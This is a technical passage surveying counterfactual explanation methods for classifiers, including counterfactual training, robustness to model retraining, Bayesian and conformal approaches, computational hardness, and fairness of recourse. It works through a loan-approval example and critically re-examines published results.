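If a classifier's faithful counterfactuals are absurd, one can change the classifier instead of the search. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate counterfactuals while the network is still learning and use them to correct it. In each pass through the data, the method does the following:

1. It picks some training inputs, assigns each a random target class, and draws a real example $x^+$ of that class.
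2. It searches for a counterfactual for each input, usually with ECCCo. A counterfactual $x'$ is "mature" once the target class reaches a chosen probability.
3. It also saves an early point from each search, before any feature has changed by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. This point serves as an adversarial example.
4. It updates the weights to reduce the ordinary classification loss, the loss on the adversarial examples, and the energy gap $\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+ \mid y^+) - \mathcal{E}_\theta(x' \mid y^+)$. Another term keeps the energies from becoming too large.

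The energy gap falls when real examples get lower energy and the model's counterfactuals get higher energy. Suppose the loan model's counterfactual is (1, 1) and the real approved applicant is (3, −0.5). The update changes the "approve" weights in proportion to the difference between the two points, (2, −1.5). Income then counts for more and time in the job for less, so the next counterfactual moves towards the people the bank has approved. As counterfactuals become more like real examples, the update shrinks towards zero.

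The tests compared a small network with one hidden layer against the same network trained normally, on nine data sets. ECCCo, without its conformal penalty, generated the counterfactuals for both networks. One measure of implausibility was the average distance from the counterfactuals to real examples. The other compared the distribution of all the counterfactuals with that of all the real examples, and is zero only if the two match.

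| Data | Reduction in distance to real examples | Reduction in difference between distributions | Valid counterfactuals, normal training | Valid counterfactuals, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0% | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 11% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit-card default | 10% | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Consumer credit | 11% | 25% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | 6% | −70% (very uncertain) | 100% | 100% |

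The reduction of up to 90% in the paper's introduction comes from a synthetic data set of concentric circles. The average across all nine data sets was 16% on the first measure and 25% on the second. On real tabular data the gains were moderate, and they were measured only on valid counterfactuals. On the income data, about a third of the searches no longer reached the target class, so part of the gain there could come from excluding the difficult cases. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals, and that training had deliberately removed many of the easy, unrealistic ones.

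Robustness improved more clearly. The researchers changed each feature of the test inputs by up to 0.1 in the direction that most increased the error. In some cases the normally trained network's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the other network remained fairly accurate. Accuracy on unaltered inputs hardly changed, except on the consumer-credit data, where it fell substantially. They suspect that meaningless associations had inflated the normal network's accuracy there. But those associations helped it predict held-out borrowers, so a bank would probably count the drop as a loss.

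The method also takes more computation than ordinary training. On the housing data, each pass involves up to 5,000 searches of 30 steps, or 150,000 gradient calculations, compared with about 16,500. The true number is lower because searches stop when they reach the required probability. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that using the method only in the second half of training also works, so it may be possible to improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

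Both parts of the method helped on their own. Lowering the energy gap produced most of the improvement in plausibility, and combining it with the adversarial loss gave the most consistent results. When REVISE supplied the counterfactuals, the gains were usually smaller, and plausibility sometimes got worse. This fits the third premise of the argument against a second model. If the autoencoder makes the counterfactuals realistic, they contain little information about what the classifier got wrong.

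Counterfactual training can also make a model rely less on features that people cannot change. The method gives the real example the counterfactual's value for each such feature, so the energy gap no longer affects that feature's weight. When age was protected this way, the network's sensitivity to it fell to zero on the credit-card data but rose from 0.16 to 0.71 on the consumer-credit data. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that other features may still act as proxies for age. A model's owner could also misuse the method to make decisions depend on features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change.

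### Auditors and applicants

Whether faithfulness or plausibility should come first depends on who will use the counterfactual. Altmeyer (2026) takes the auditor's side in the dissertation *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, arguing that "inducing plausibility at all costs is a misguided paradigm for explainable AI" because it can lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it.

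This seems right for an auditor or a developer. The loan model confidently approves an applicant at (5, 5), although the bank has no records of anyone like that. A search that stays near approved applicants would never reveal this. An auditor should therefore run searches without a data constraint, such as ECCCo. The energy is a weak guide for ordinary classifiers, which is a reason to use the Wachter search as well, since its results don't depend on how the network sets its logits.

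A loan applicant who follows a realistic counterfactual and gets approved doesn't care that the model would also have approved an absurd profile. Following ECCCo on an ordinary network could take her much farther from the borrowers the bank has approved, as it did on the credit data. REVISE would serve her better when it works, but about a third of its counterfactuals on that data set didn't reach the target class.

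The applicant's interests are closer to the auditor's if she wants to contest the decision, which is one of the purposes Wachter and colleagues gave for counterfactuals. If the model would have approved her after a trivial change to a feature unrelated to repaying a loan, she would have good grounds for a complaint, but a search designed to return only realistic profiles could hide this. A bank could give her both a realistic counterfactual as advice and the nearest one as a description of the model. A large difference between them would also be a sign that the bank's classifier may need retraining.

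## Do well-supported counterfactuals survive changes to the model?

An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her at (1, 1) may need two years to get there, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. A counterfactual has *robustness to model change* if it stays valid under the new model. The problem can also arise without any delay, because several models often fit the same data about equally well, which is called *predictive multiplicity*. A counterfactual for the bank's model may fail under another model that the bank could just as reasonably have chosen.

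The three loan models that fit the bank's records about equally well give these approval probabilities:

| Counterfactual | Original model | Second linear model | Curved model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| (2.10, 2.10) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| (5, 5) | 0.9997 | 0.9992 | 0.12 |

The nearest counterfactual, (1, 1), is not valid under the second linear model because it lies exactly on the original decision boundary, and almost any retraining moves the boundary a little. The point (5, 5) is valid under the second linear model but not under the curved one. Only (2.10, 2.10) is valid under all three models.

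Low epistemic uncertainty should therefore help, because it means that the models that fit the data already agree at a point, and a retrained model will probably be another such model. But a counterfactual also has to lie far enough past the boundary that the likely disagreement between models doesn't reverse the decision. The original and curved models agree exactly at (1, 1), but the slightest shift there can still turn approval into denial. Data support doesn't guarantee enough distance from the boundary either. The search with a density condition ended at (2.09, −0.09), close to real approved applicants, but that point's features also add up to 2, so the second linear model rejects it too.

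The argument also assumes that the new data resemble the old. If a recession changes who repays, the new model may differ from every model that fitted the earlier records.

### Noisier data and different counterfactuals

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) generated about 100,000 counterfactuals to see how much they change as a classifier gets worse. They used six artificial and three real data sets, four kinds of classifier, and four search methods that all look for nearby counterfactuals. They raised aleatoric uncertainty in steps by adding random noise to the features and flipping some labels, then measured how far each person's counterfactual had moved from the one at the lowest noise level.

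On two of the artificial data sets, the distance doubled or tripled as accuracy fell by 25%. On census income data, with a random forest and NICE, a method that draws on nearby training examples, the median distance rose 28%, from 36 to 46, while accuracy fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Christodoulou and Sun conclude that small losses of accuracy cause disproportionate changes in counterfactuals. However, the percentage changes in distance and accuracy are hard to compare, because the distance is zero by definition at the lowest noise level and can only grow from there.

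Their most striking example is a 28-year-old man in the census data with no capital gains. At four rising noise levels, his counterfactual had capital gains of 40,640, 61,569, 82,140 and 81,960, and an age of 25, 25, 61 and 19. They generated these counterfactuals with DiCE, using random search because its gradient option did not work in their software. On a simple data set with two features, DiCE's counterfactuals for a logistic regression changed by a median of 0.82 even at low noise, while those from an exact solver changed by a median of 0.00. Much of the instability in the man's counterfactuals may therefore come from the search and not from the model.

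Two of their other results bear directly on uncertainty-aware methods. They trained a Bayesian logistic regression and searched for counterfactuals using either its average weights or the whole distribution over weights. The whole distribution brought no significant gain, unsurprisingly, since both searches minimised distance and so ended near the boundary. They also tested epistemic uncertainty on one artificial data set by leaving out some features or changing the form of the noise, and the counterfactuals shifted only slightly. But they did not reduce the number of training examples, so they did not test the kind of uncertainty that data-support methods are meant to guard against.

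The study also does not measure whether earlier counterfactuals remain valid under the changed model. A new model's nearest counterfactual can be far from the old one even when the old one is still valid, so these distances show that advice changes but not that earlier advice fails.

### When the person changes and the model does not

In this literature, "robustness" often means that two similar people get similar counterfactuals from the same model, rather than that a counterfactual survives changes to the model. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) study robustness in the first sense in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* and argue that it is a matter of fairness. If two applicants with similar finances both fail to get a loan, one should not hear that she needs slightly more income while the other hears that he must change several things.

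They prove that for a linear classifier with $d$ features, adding random noise of variance 1 to every feature of a person's data moves the nearest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of $d - 1$. The nearest counterfactual is the projection of the person's data onto the decision boundary, so it moves with the data in every direction except the one perpendicular to the boundary.

They then compared nearest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which also had to satisfy a density condition like Artelt and Hammer's. The table shows the median change in the counterfactual for a softmax regression, measured as a sum of absolute changes. Noise of this kind changes a feature by 0.8 on average, so the last column is 0.8 times the number of features.

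| Data | Nearest | Plausible | The noise itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (13 features) | 10.16 | 1.87 | 10.4 |
| Breast tumours (30 features) | 24.04 | 22.48 | 23.9 |
| Handwritten digits (64 features) | 53.71 | 48.78 | 51.1 |

Plausible counterfactuals were more stable here and for the two other kinds of classifier, but the gain was large only on the wine data. In the last column, the nearest counterfactuals moved about as far as the person did, which suggests they were not erratic. Moving that far is arguably what similar treatment requires when two people differ that much. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so the results do not show whether plausible counterfactuals survive retraining.

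### Equally accurate models

The best direct evidence for plain data-support methods comes from Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*. Using the Give Me Some Credit records and the home-loan data, they generated counterfactuals for one classifier, either a linear model or a random forest, and counted how many stayed valid under others with similar accuracy. These were either models of the same type with an error rate within 0.05 of the original's, or models of a different type.

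Two of the three search methods looked for the smallest change, one by searching outward from the person and the other by using integer programming on linear models. The third, like REVISE, searched the latent space of a variational autoencoder. Its data-supported counterfactuals stayed valid more often in nearly every comparison. The exception was on the home-loan data, where they did slightly worse when a linear model replaced a random forest. Pawelczyk and colleagues report the results only as plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

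The case of one borrower in the credit data suggests a reason. He had been 30 to 59 days late with payments three times and more than 90 days late four times. The table shows what two of the methods recommended for him.

| Number of late payments | Borrower | Integer programming | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 days | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 60 to 89 days | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| More than 90 days | 4 | 4 | 0 |

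The integer program's counterfactual has the borrower paying 60 to 89 days late two more times. For that to help, the linear model must have given such delays a favorable weight. The three late-payment counts tend to rise and fall together, so the data give little information about how much weight each should get, and another equally accurate model could easily give the 60-to-89-day count the opposite sign. The autoencoder's counterfactual sets all three counts to zero, as they are for most people who repay, and any accurate model should score that change favorably.

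This explanation fits the idea that data support protects against model change, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of data support. The autoencoder's counterfactuals also involved larger changes, so they may have ended farther past the boundary, which alone would make them more robust. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a condition under which methods that seek the smallest change would be more robust, and they have no theorem that favours data support in general. An error margin of 0.05 is also wide, and a bank might not regard a model that makes five more mistakes per hundred applicants as equally good.

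### Asking for confidence and agreement together

Bayesian methods try to find robust counterfactuals by averaging over versions of the model drawn from the *posterior*, the distribution over network weights that Bayesian training produces. BayesCF, which Batten and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for counterfactuals on a Bayesian neural network. In a later comparison, its search used no separate model of the data, and the only weight to tune was the one on distance from the factual.

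That comparison comes from Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, who propose a method called PSCE (Probabilistically Safe Counterfactual Explanations). It looks for a counterfactual $x'$ that meets two conditions over the posterior:

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\bigl[p(y^+ \mid x', \omega)\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_\omega\bigl[p(y^+ \mid x', \omega)\bigr] \le \epsilon.$$

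Here $\omega$ stands for the weights and $y^+$ for the target class. Duell and Fan set $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the average probability must be at least 0.95 and the variance at most 0.01. The variance is their measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The search minimises a weighted sum of five terms. The first is the classification loss averaged over the posterior, which the Schut search also uses. The second and third are penalties that apply only while a condition is not met. The fourth is the distance from the factual in the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The fifth rewards a high value of the autoencoder's lower bound on the log density of $x'$, which keeps the counterfactual plausible.

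The two conditions limit how many versions of the model the counterfactual can fail on. If the average probability is at least 0.95, at most 10% of the versions can give a probability of 0.5 or less. Adding the variance limit lowers this bound to 4.7%, by a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality. So if retraining amounted to drawing another version from the same posterior, the counterfactual would fail less than 5% of the time.

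However, the variance condition matters only in a narrow range. A quantity between 0 and 1 with an average of $m$ has a variance of at most $m(1-m)$. At an average of 0.99, the variance is at most 0.0099, which is within the limit. Any counterfactual that reaches the 0.99 threshold of Schut and colleagues therefore satisfies both PSCE conditions.

### How far can retraining lower the probability?

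Duell and Fan also prove a guarantee for the case where new data change the posterior itself. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is zero when they are identical. Let $p_1$ be the old posterior, $p_2$ the new one, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ the average probabilities of the target class under each. Their Theorem 1 states that

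$$\pi_2 \ge (1-\delta) - 2\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1)}.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Write $f(\omega)$ for the probability that the weights $\omega$ give to the target class. The change in the average is then $\pi_2 - \pi_1 = \int f(\omega)\,\bigl(p_2(\omega) - p_1(\omega)\bigr)\,d\omega$.
2. Since $f$ is never above 1, the size of this integral is at most $\int |p_2 - p_1|\,d\omega$. This is twice the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
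3. Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Substituting this and $\pi_1 \ge 1-\delta$ gives the theorem.

In their worked example, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the counterfactual should keep a probability of at least 0.5. This requires $0.95 - 2\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2} \ge 0.5$, so the square root can be at most 0.225 and the KL divergence at most 0.101.

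The theorem is correct, but the factor of 2 is unnecessary. Both posteriors integrate to 1, so subtracting a constant from $f$ leaves the integral in step 1 unchanged. Subtracting ½ gives $|f - ½| \le ½$, which halves the bound in step 2. The probability can therefore fall by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and the KL divergence in the example can be as large as 0.405, four times the original limit.

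Their Theorem 2 limits the rise in variance to $6\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, and the same correction reduces the 6 to 3. Even with the correction, the bound is weak. For a KL divergence of 0.00033, typical of their tests, the original version allows the variance to rise from 0.01 to 0.087. In the same test, Theorem 1 guarantees a new average of at least 0.972, which alone keeps the variance below 0.028.

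Theorem 1 depends only on the average probability, not on the variance limit or the autoencoder, so a counterfactual from any other method gets the same guarantee if it has the same average probability. That includes (5, 5) if the posterior contains only linear models. The guarantee therefore depends on confidence under the old posterior, whether or not any data support the counterfactual.

### What the tests of PSCE cover

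To test the bound, Duell and Fan trained a Bayesian network on 95% of the tumour data and then added the rest in steps of 1%, about five patients at a time. They updated only the last layer, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Through five updates, the probability they tracked stayed between 0.997 and 1, above the bound, which stayed between 0.968 and 0.984. But the model had barely changed, so a counterfactual from almost any method that requires high confidence would probably have survived as well.

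They chose the small learning rate because larger ones made the bound too loose to be useful. The KL divergence adds up the changes in every weight, so it grows with the size of the network. Their network for the tumour data has 4,130 weights. If retraining shifted the mean of each weight by the same number of standard deviations and left the standard deviations unchanged, a shift of only 0.007 standard deviations would reach the limit of 0.101. With the corrected limit of 0.405, the shift could be 0.014. Retraining the network from a new random start would almost certainly exceed both limits, and the theorem would then give no guarantee, even if the new network made nearly the same predictions.

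The KL divergence is also unknown when the applicant gets her counterfactual. Once the bank has the new model, running the counterfactual through it takes less work than computing the bound. The theorem would be more useful as a constraint on the bank, which could promise to keep its updates below a certain KL divergence. The theorem could not cover a switch from a neural network to a random forest, since the two have no weights in common.

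Duell and Fan also compared PSCE with BayesCF, the Schut search, the Wachter search and ROAR, a method designed for robustness to model change. This broader comparison tested robustness to small changes to the factual, not to the model. It used five data sets and two approximations to the posterior, Bayesian networks and dropout. To calculate their "robustness ratio", they moved the factual by 0.001 and divided the squared distance between the old and new counterfactuals by the squared distance from the factual to its counterfactual. PSCE had the lowest, and so best, ratio in nine of ten comparisons. On chest X-rays with a Bayesian network, for example, it scored 0.26, compared with 1.02 for the Schut search and 1.19 for BayesCF.

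The comparison measures stability for similar people, the property that Artelt and colleagues studied. The paper's title claims validity after model updates, but the comparison does not report how often each method's counterfactuals stayed valid after one. It also included every counterfactual returned by the searches, whether or not it met the two conditions. With a Bayesian network on the tumour data, only 87% of PSCE's counterfactuals were valid under the original model, so the theorem did not apply to the rest. PSCE's counterfactuals were closer to real examples than those of the other methods, although another measure of realism gave a conflicting result on the tumour data. Duell and Fan leave tests under continual learning and drifting data to future work.

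### Seeking robustness directly

Other methods search directly for robust counterfactuals instead of relying on low uncertainty to make them robust. *Robust optimisation* specifies a set of possible model changes and searches for a point that stays valid under all of them. Suppose the bank expects each weight in its loan model, and the constant, to change by at most 0.1. In the worst case the log-odds are $0.9(x_1+x_2) - 2.1$, so the nearest robust counterfactual is about (1.17, 1.17), at a distance of 1.65 from the applicant. Requiring a probability of 0.95, as PSCE does, would move her to (2.47, 2.47), at a distance of 3.50.

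The smaller demand is enough only if the bank has chosen the right set of model changes. The point (1.17, 1.17) is also still about 2.5 from the centre of the approved applicants, so a counterfactual can be robust to these changes without being well supported by the data. Jiang, Lan and colleagues therefore seek both properties in *Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation*.

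Hamman and colleagues (2023) and Stepka and colleagues (2025) instead guarantee only that the counterfactual stays valid with high probability. Duell and Fan describe both as post-hoc methods, which repair an existing counterfactual. Hamman and colleagues' method, like PSCE, is based on the idea that a point deep inside the target class is likely to survive small shifts of the boundary. Stepka and colleagues' method works with any type of classifier, while PSCE's theorem does not cover every type.

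To handle predictive multiplicity, one can also search over several models at once. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (Alfano, Gould and Leofante, 2025) defines counterfactuals for such sets of models and illustrates them with legal and medical cases. Kinjo extends the probabilistic interpretation of distance minimisation by averaging the distributions over counterfactuals that the different models produce. With equal weights and the default settings, a point's score depends on the average of the models' probabilities, multiplied by the prior that favours small changes. Candidates A and B have the same average probability, so they would score the same at equal distances, although one of the models rejects B. The average loss in the Schut search and PSCE avoids this, so it is the better choice for finding a point that all the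 models accept.

A bank could also remove the problem for the applicant by promising to honour a counterfactual for a fixed period, even if it changes its model. Pawelczyk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they knew of no legal framework for people whose recommended changes turn out to be insufficient after an update. The promise would shift the risk of a bad prediction to the bank, giving it a reason to recommend only profiles like those of borrowers who have repaid.

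## What do they cost compared with the nearest counterfactual?

Advice based on borrowers who have repaid is safer than advice based on a profile just past the decision boundary, but a loan applicant usually has to change more to follow it. She never has to change less, because a search with an uncertainty constraint or penalty must still return a valid counterfactual, and the nearest counterfactual is already the closest valid one. A constraint adds distance unless the nearest counterfactual already satisfies it.

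The extra distance depends on the measure used. When the density condition moved the loan applicant's counterfactual from (1, 1) to (2.09, −0.09), the straight-line distance rose by 48%, but the sum of absolute changes rose by only 9%, from 2 to 2.18. The point (2, 0) has the same sum as (1, 1) and is much closer to the approved applicants, so the counterfactual can gain some support without any extra distance by that measure.

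### The CONFEX benchmark

Bilkhoo and colleagues compared CONFEX with other searches on four tabular data sets. On each, they trained a neural network with 50 hidden units and a random forest of five trees, generated 100 counterfactuals per method, and then repeated the process once. They measured distance as the sum of absolute changes, with numerical features scaled from 0 to 1. Their plausibility score averages +1 for each counterfactual that passes an outlier test and −1 for each that fails, so a score of 0.38 means that 69% passed.

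Sensitivity is how far the counterfactual moves when the person's data change a little, divided by the counterfactual's distance from the person. The table gives it in tenths, as the paper does, so 41.83 means a move of about four times that distance. These are the results for the neural networks at an error rate of 0.1:

| Method | Housing: distance | Housing: plausibility | Housing: sensitivity | German Credit: distance | German Credit: plausibility |
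|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest | 0.02 | 0.38 | 41.83 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| Wachter search | 0.08 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| ECCCo | 0.35 | −0.61 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Schut search, one network | 1.71 | −0.98 | 0.13 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| CONFEX-Naive | 0.03 | 0.36 | 15.70 | 1.83 | 0.23 |
| CONFEX-Tree | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 1.00 |

On the California housing data, CONFEX-Tree's counterfactuals were ten times as far from the original input as the nearest ones, and the share that passed the outlier test rose from 69% to 86%. Despite the tenfold ratio, the extra distance was only 0.19, about a fifth of one feature's range in total across eight features. On German Credit, the extra distance was 0.89, nearly the full range of one feature, and the share that passed rose from 75% to 100%.

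Sensitivity fell by a factor of 160 on the housing data. The score divides by the counterfactual's distance from the person, so a counterfactual ten times farther away would score about ten times lower even if it moved just as much. That leaves a factor of about 15 attributable to a real gain in stability.

On the housing data, ECCCo and the Schut search produced counterfactuals that were farther from the original inputs than CONFEX-Tree's and less plausible than the nearest counterfactual. Only about 20% and 1% of them, respectively, passed the outlier test. The comparison put both methods at a disadvantage, since Bilkhoo and colleagues ran the Schut search on one network, without the ensemble meant to reveal a lack of data, and they note that ECCCo relies on energy-based training to produce plausible results. Still, a bank that runs these searches on an ordinary network has no reason to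 expect better. Measured by average distance to the closest tenth of target-class examples, ECCCo did about as well as the nearest counterfactual (0.20 against 0.21), while CONFEX-Tree did better, at 0.16.

### Distances below the minimum

In the German Credit column, three methods have shorter average distances than the exact nearest counterfactual. Bilkhoo and colleagues explain that this happens because these methods do not always return valid counterfactuals. On German Credit, 84% of the Wachter search's counterfactuals were valid, as were 79% of ECCCo's (84% according to a table in the same paper). The averages leave out the invalid ones, so they may cover mostly people for whom a valid counterfactual was easy to find.

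Invalid results cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose all methods explained the same people, and the Wachter search's average of 0.40 covers the 84% for whom it succeeded. The remaining 16% would then need an average nearest distance of about 8.5 to bring the overall average of the exact nearest distance to 1.69. That is hardly possible when a numerical feature can contribute at most 1. The likelier cause is that the methods handled categories differently. The exact solver had to choose a whole category, whereas a gradient search that can set "owns a house" to 0.3 doesn't have to move as far. Bilkhoo and colleagues mention this difference in encoding for some of the tree-based methods.

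On Adult Income, CONFEX-Tree's average distance was 1.09, while the exact nearest counterfactual's was 1.23, although both methods used the same solver and encoding. If the solver finished, no counterfactual for a given person can be closer than the exact nearest one, so the averages probably cover different people. CONFEX finds no counterfactual for some inputs, and Bilkhoo and colleagues count those failures separately. In one setting on Give Me Some Credit, it failed for 49% of people because one of the classes had no region with a single-label set.

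### Diminishing returns

Bilkhoo and colleagues chose the bandwidth, the size of CONFEX-Tree's neighbourhoods, that gave the best plausibility score, and then reported that score. The other bandwidths show how support changes with distance on the housing data:

| Setting | Distance | Share that passed the outlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest | 0.02 | 69% |
| Bandwidth 0.45, error rate 0.1 | 0.04 | 71% |
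| Bandwidth 0.2, error rate 0.1 | 0.07 | 78% |
| Bandwidth 0.1, error rate 0.1 | 0.12 | 83% |
| Bandwidth 0.05, error rate 0.1 | 0.21 | 86% |
| Bandwidth 0.05, error rate 0.05 | 0.53 | 90% |

The first 0.10 of extra distance raised the share by about 13 points, and the next 0.41 raised it by about 8. A bank would get most of the benefit from a fairly mild constraint.

On Give Me Some Credit, the nearest counterfactuals for the neural network left little room for improvement. Their average distance was 0.03, and 97% of them passed the outlier test. CONFEX-Naive, which demands more confidence without using any local data, produced counterfactuals eight times as far away at an error rate of 0.01, and only 2% of them passed.

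Every method did poorly on Adult Income. The best setting of CONFEX-Tree for the neural network scored 0.01, better than the nearest counterfactual (−0.17) but worse than the Wachter search (0.23). However, only 70% of the counterfactuals from the Wachter search were valid. Bilkhoo and colleagues split the tree by work class and ignored the other categorical features when forming neighbourhoods, to avoid creating too many small groups. A box could therefore mix people with different occupations and marital statuses, and the search may have combined those values in ways that rarely occur. So their claim that CONFEX consistently outperforms the alternatives holds for the two data sets in their main text but not for Adult Income.

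### Leaving distance out of the search

Sokol and colleagues also compared their method, with and without its distance term, against Growing Spheres, DiCE, FACE and CLUE on their nine data sets. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the person until one falls in a different class. The table gives medians over the data sets for which each method returned results.

| Method | Data sets with results | Distance from the factual | Distance to the nearest real example | Probability of the target class |
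|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 9 | 33.6 | 29.4 | 0.98 |
| Uncertainty plus distance | 9 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Growing Spheres | 8 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| DiCE | 9 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| FACE | 7 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| CLUE | 1 | 22.2 | 10.2 | 0.66 |

Without the distance term, the method was the worst of all on distance and on closeness to real examples. It was also unstable, with a median gap of 3.7 between the counterfactuals of two similar people. Adding the distance term cut the gap to 1.2. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the version with the distance term is the most stable of all, but its gap was smaller than DiCE's on only three of the seven data sets where both had a score.

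On the Titanic passenger data, the distance term lowered the target probability from 0.99 to 0.51, barely enough to change the class. On the breast-cancer data, it failed to bring the counterfactuals close to the factual. They were still 755 away, compared with 2.4 for DiCE. Sokol and colleagues left such outliers out of their plots to make them readable, so the plots look more favourable than the full results.

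This benchmark has no exact solver, so it can't show how much farther a counterfactual must be to have data support. Growing Spheres looks only for a nearby counterfactual, yet on seven of eight data sets its results were farther from the input than those of the method with an uncertainty penalty. FACE returns only real records, and on six of seven data sets those records were closer than the penalised method's counterfactuals. No real record can be closer than the true nearest counterfactual, so most of these searches stopped well short of the optimum. For heuristics like these, a better search could easily affect distance more than the constraint does. CLUE's poor results are also uninformative because it has no target class.

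### The computing bill

Sokol and colleagues say that their method is more principled "at negligible cost", but they don't count the 20 networks it needs. If the search samples 10 points around each candidate, every step evaluates 20 networks at 11 points, for a total of 220 evaluations, compared with one for a Wachter search on a single network. A bank that already runs an ensemble needs extra computation only for the search. CONFEX needs one classifier but sets aside a fifth of the data for calibration, and those records can't be used to train the model.

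The difficulty of finding the exact optimum depends on the model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys how the computation required grows with the size of the model and the number of features. It considers the problem of deciding whether a valid counterfactual exists within a given distance. For a single linear classifier or a single decision tree, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For a ReLU network the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterfactual can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

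Uncertainty-aware methods can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for one linear classifier but NP-complete for an ensemble of them. It also becomes NP-complete for a single linear classifier if a ReLU network is used to check plausibility. A simpler description of the data avoids this. For example, the elliptical regions of Artelt and Hammer leave a convex problem in each ellipse, which solvers handle well. If the classifier is itself a ReLU network, the problem is NP-complete with or without a plausibility check.

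In the worst case, even approximate counterfactuals are hard to compute. By an earlier theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the shortest distance for a ReLU network with $n$ neurons, unless P = NP (which would make all such problems easy and is widely disbelieved). With 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7. Artelt and colleagues prove a stronger result for the original Wachter objective, the sum of prediction loss and weighted distance. For binary features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

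Their proofs translate logic puzzles into models, so that finding a good counterfactual would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. A bank's model is unlikely to encode such a puzzle. The results describe the worst case, most of them assume categorical features, and according to the survey, heuristics often give useful explanations anyway. Bilkhoo and colleagues solved their problems exactly, with networks of 50 hidden units. Such a network has up to $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) combinations of active and inactive units, but a solver can usually rule out most of them without checking each one.

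### What the extra distance asks of a person

Distance in scaled features is a poor measure of effort. Suppose the loan applicant earns £30,000, one standard deviation of income is £15,000, and her pay rises by 5% a year. She would reach the £45,000 income at (1, 1) in about 8 years and the roughly £61,000 income at (2.09, −0.09) in nearly 15. The second point is 48% farther away in a straight line, but its income takes 76% longer to reach.

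The wait gets her a profile that the bank has approved more often. If the bank has rejected nine applicants for each one it approved, as in the earlier example, it had approved about 1% of past applicants with the profile (1, 1) and 37% of those with the profile (2.09, −0.09). The nearest counterfactual, (1, 1), therefore works only while the bank keeps a model that misjudges applicants with that profile. Neither profile is good advice if she needs the loan this year, and a counterfactual that lowers the amount she asks for might serve her better.

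### Unequal cost across groups

Even plain counterfactuals require more change from some groups than from others. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) trained a logistic regression on German credit data without using gender, then compared men and women who had the same actual outcome and similar predicted risk. The easiest sufficient change still differed in difficulty between them. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study of credit and recidivism prediction in which some demographic groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, to get the same result. It attributes the gap to where the decision boundary lies relative to each group's distribution. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) proposes a measure of the extra burden on the disadvantaged group that is zero when that group has the easier path.

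Data-support constraints could widen these gaps, though no study seems to have compared constrained and unconstrained searches group by group. The closest evidence comes from *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), which compared recourse by gender and race. Its method was typically fairer than the alternatives and reached more people in each group. The paper attributes this partly to the method's not depending heavily on the data distribution, but notes that another method with the same independence gave less fair results.

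In the loan example, suppose the same classifier judges two demographic groups with identical finances, and CONFEX requires neighbours to belong to the same group. The larger group has 900 rejected and 100 approved calibration records, and the smaller has 90 and 10. At an error rate of 0.1, a counterfactual needs at least 9 records nearby. The larger group can expect about 16 at the centre of its approved cluster, but the smaller can expect fewer than 2 there and no more than about 5 anywhere the model approves. The smaller group's members would therefore get no counterfactual.

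Density thresholds can have a similar effect even though they don't refer to groups. Suppose 90% of approved applicants form one round cluster and the other 10%, perhaps recent immigrants with short credit histories, form another with the same spread, far from the first. The median density is then 44% of the density at the main cluster's centre, while the density at the smaller cluster's centre is only 11% of that at the main cluster's centre. A threshold at the median, the setting Wielopolski and colleagues used, therefore excludes every real person in the smaller cluster, and a rejected applicant near that cluster would have to become like the majority to meet it.

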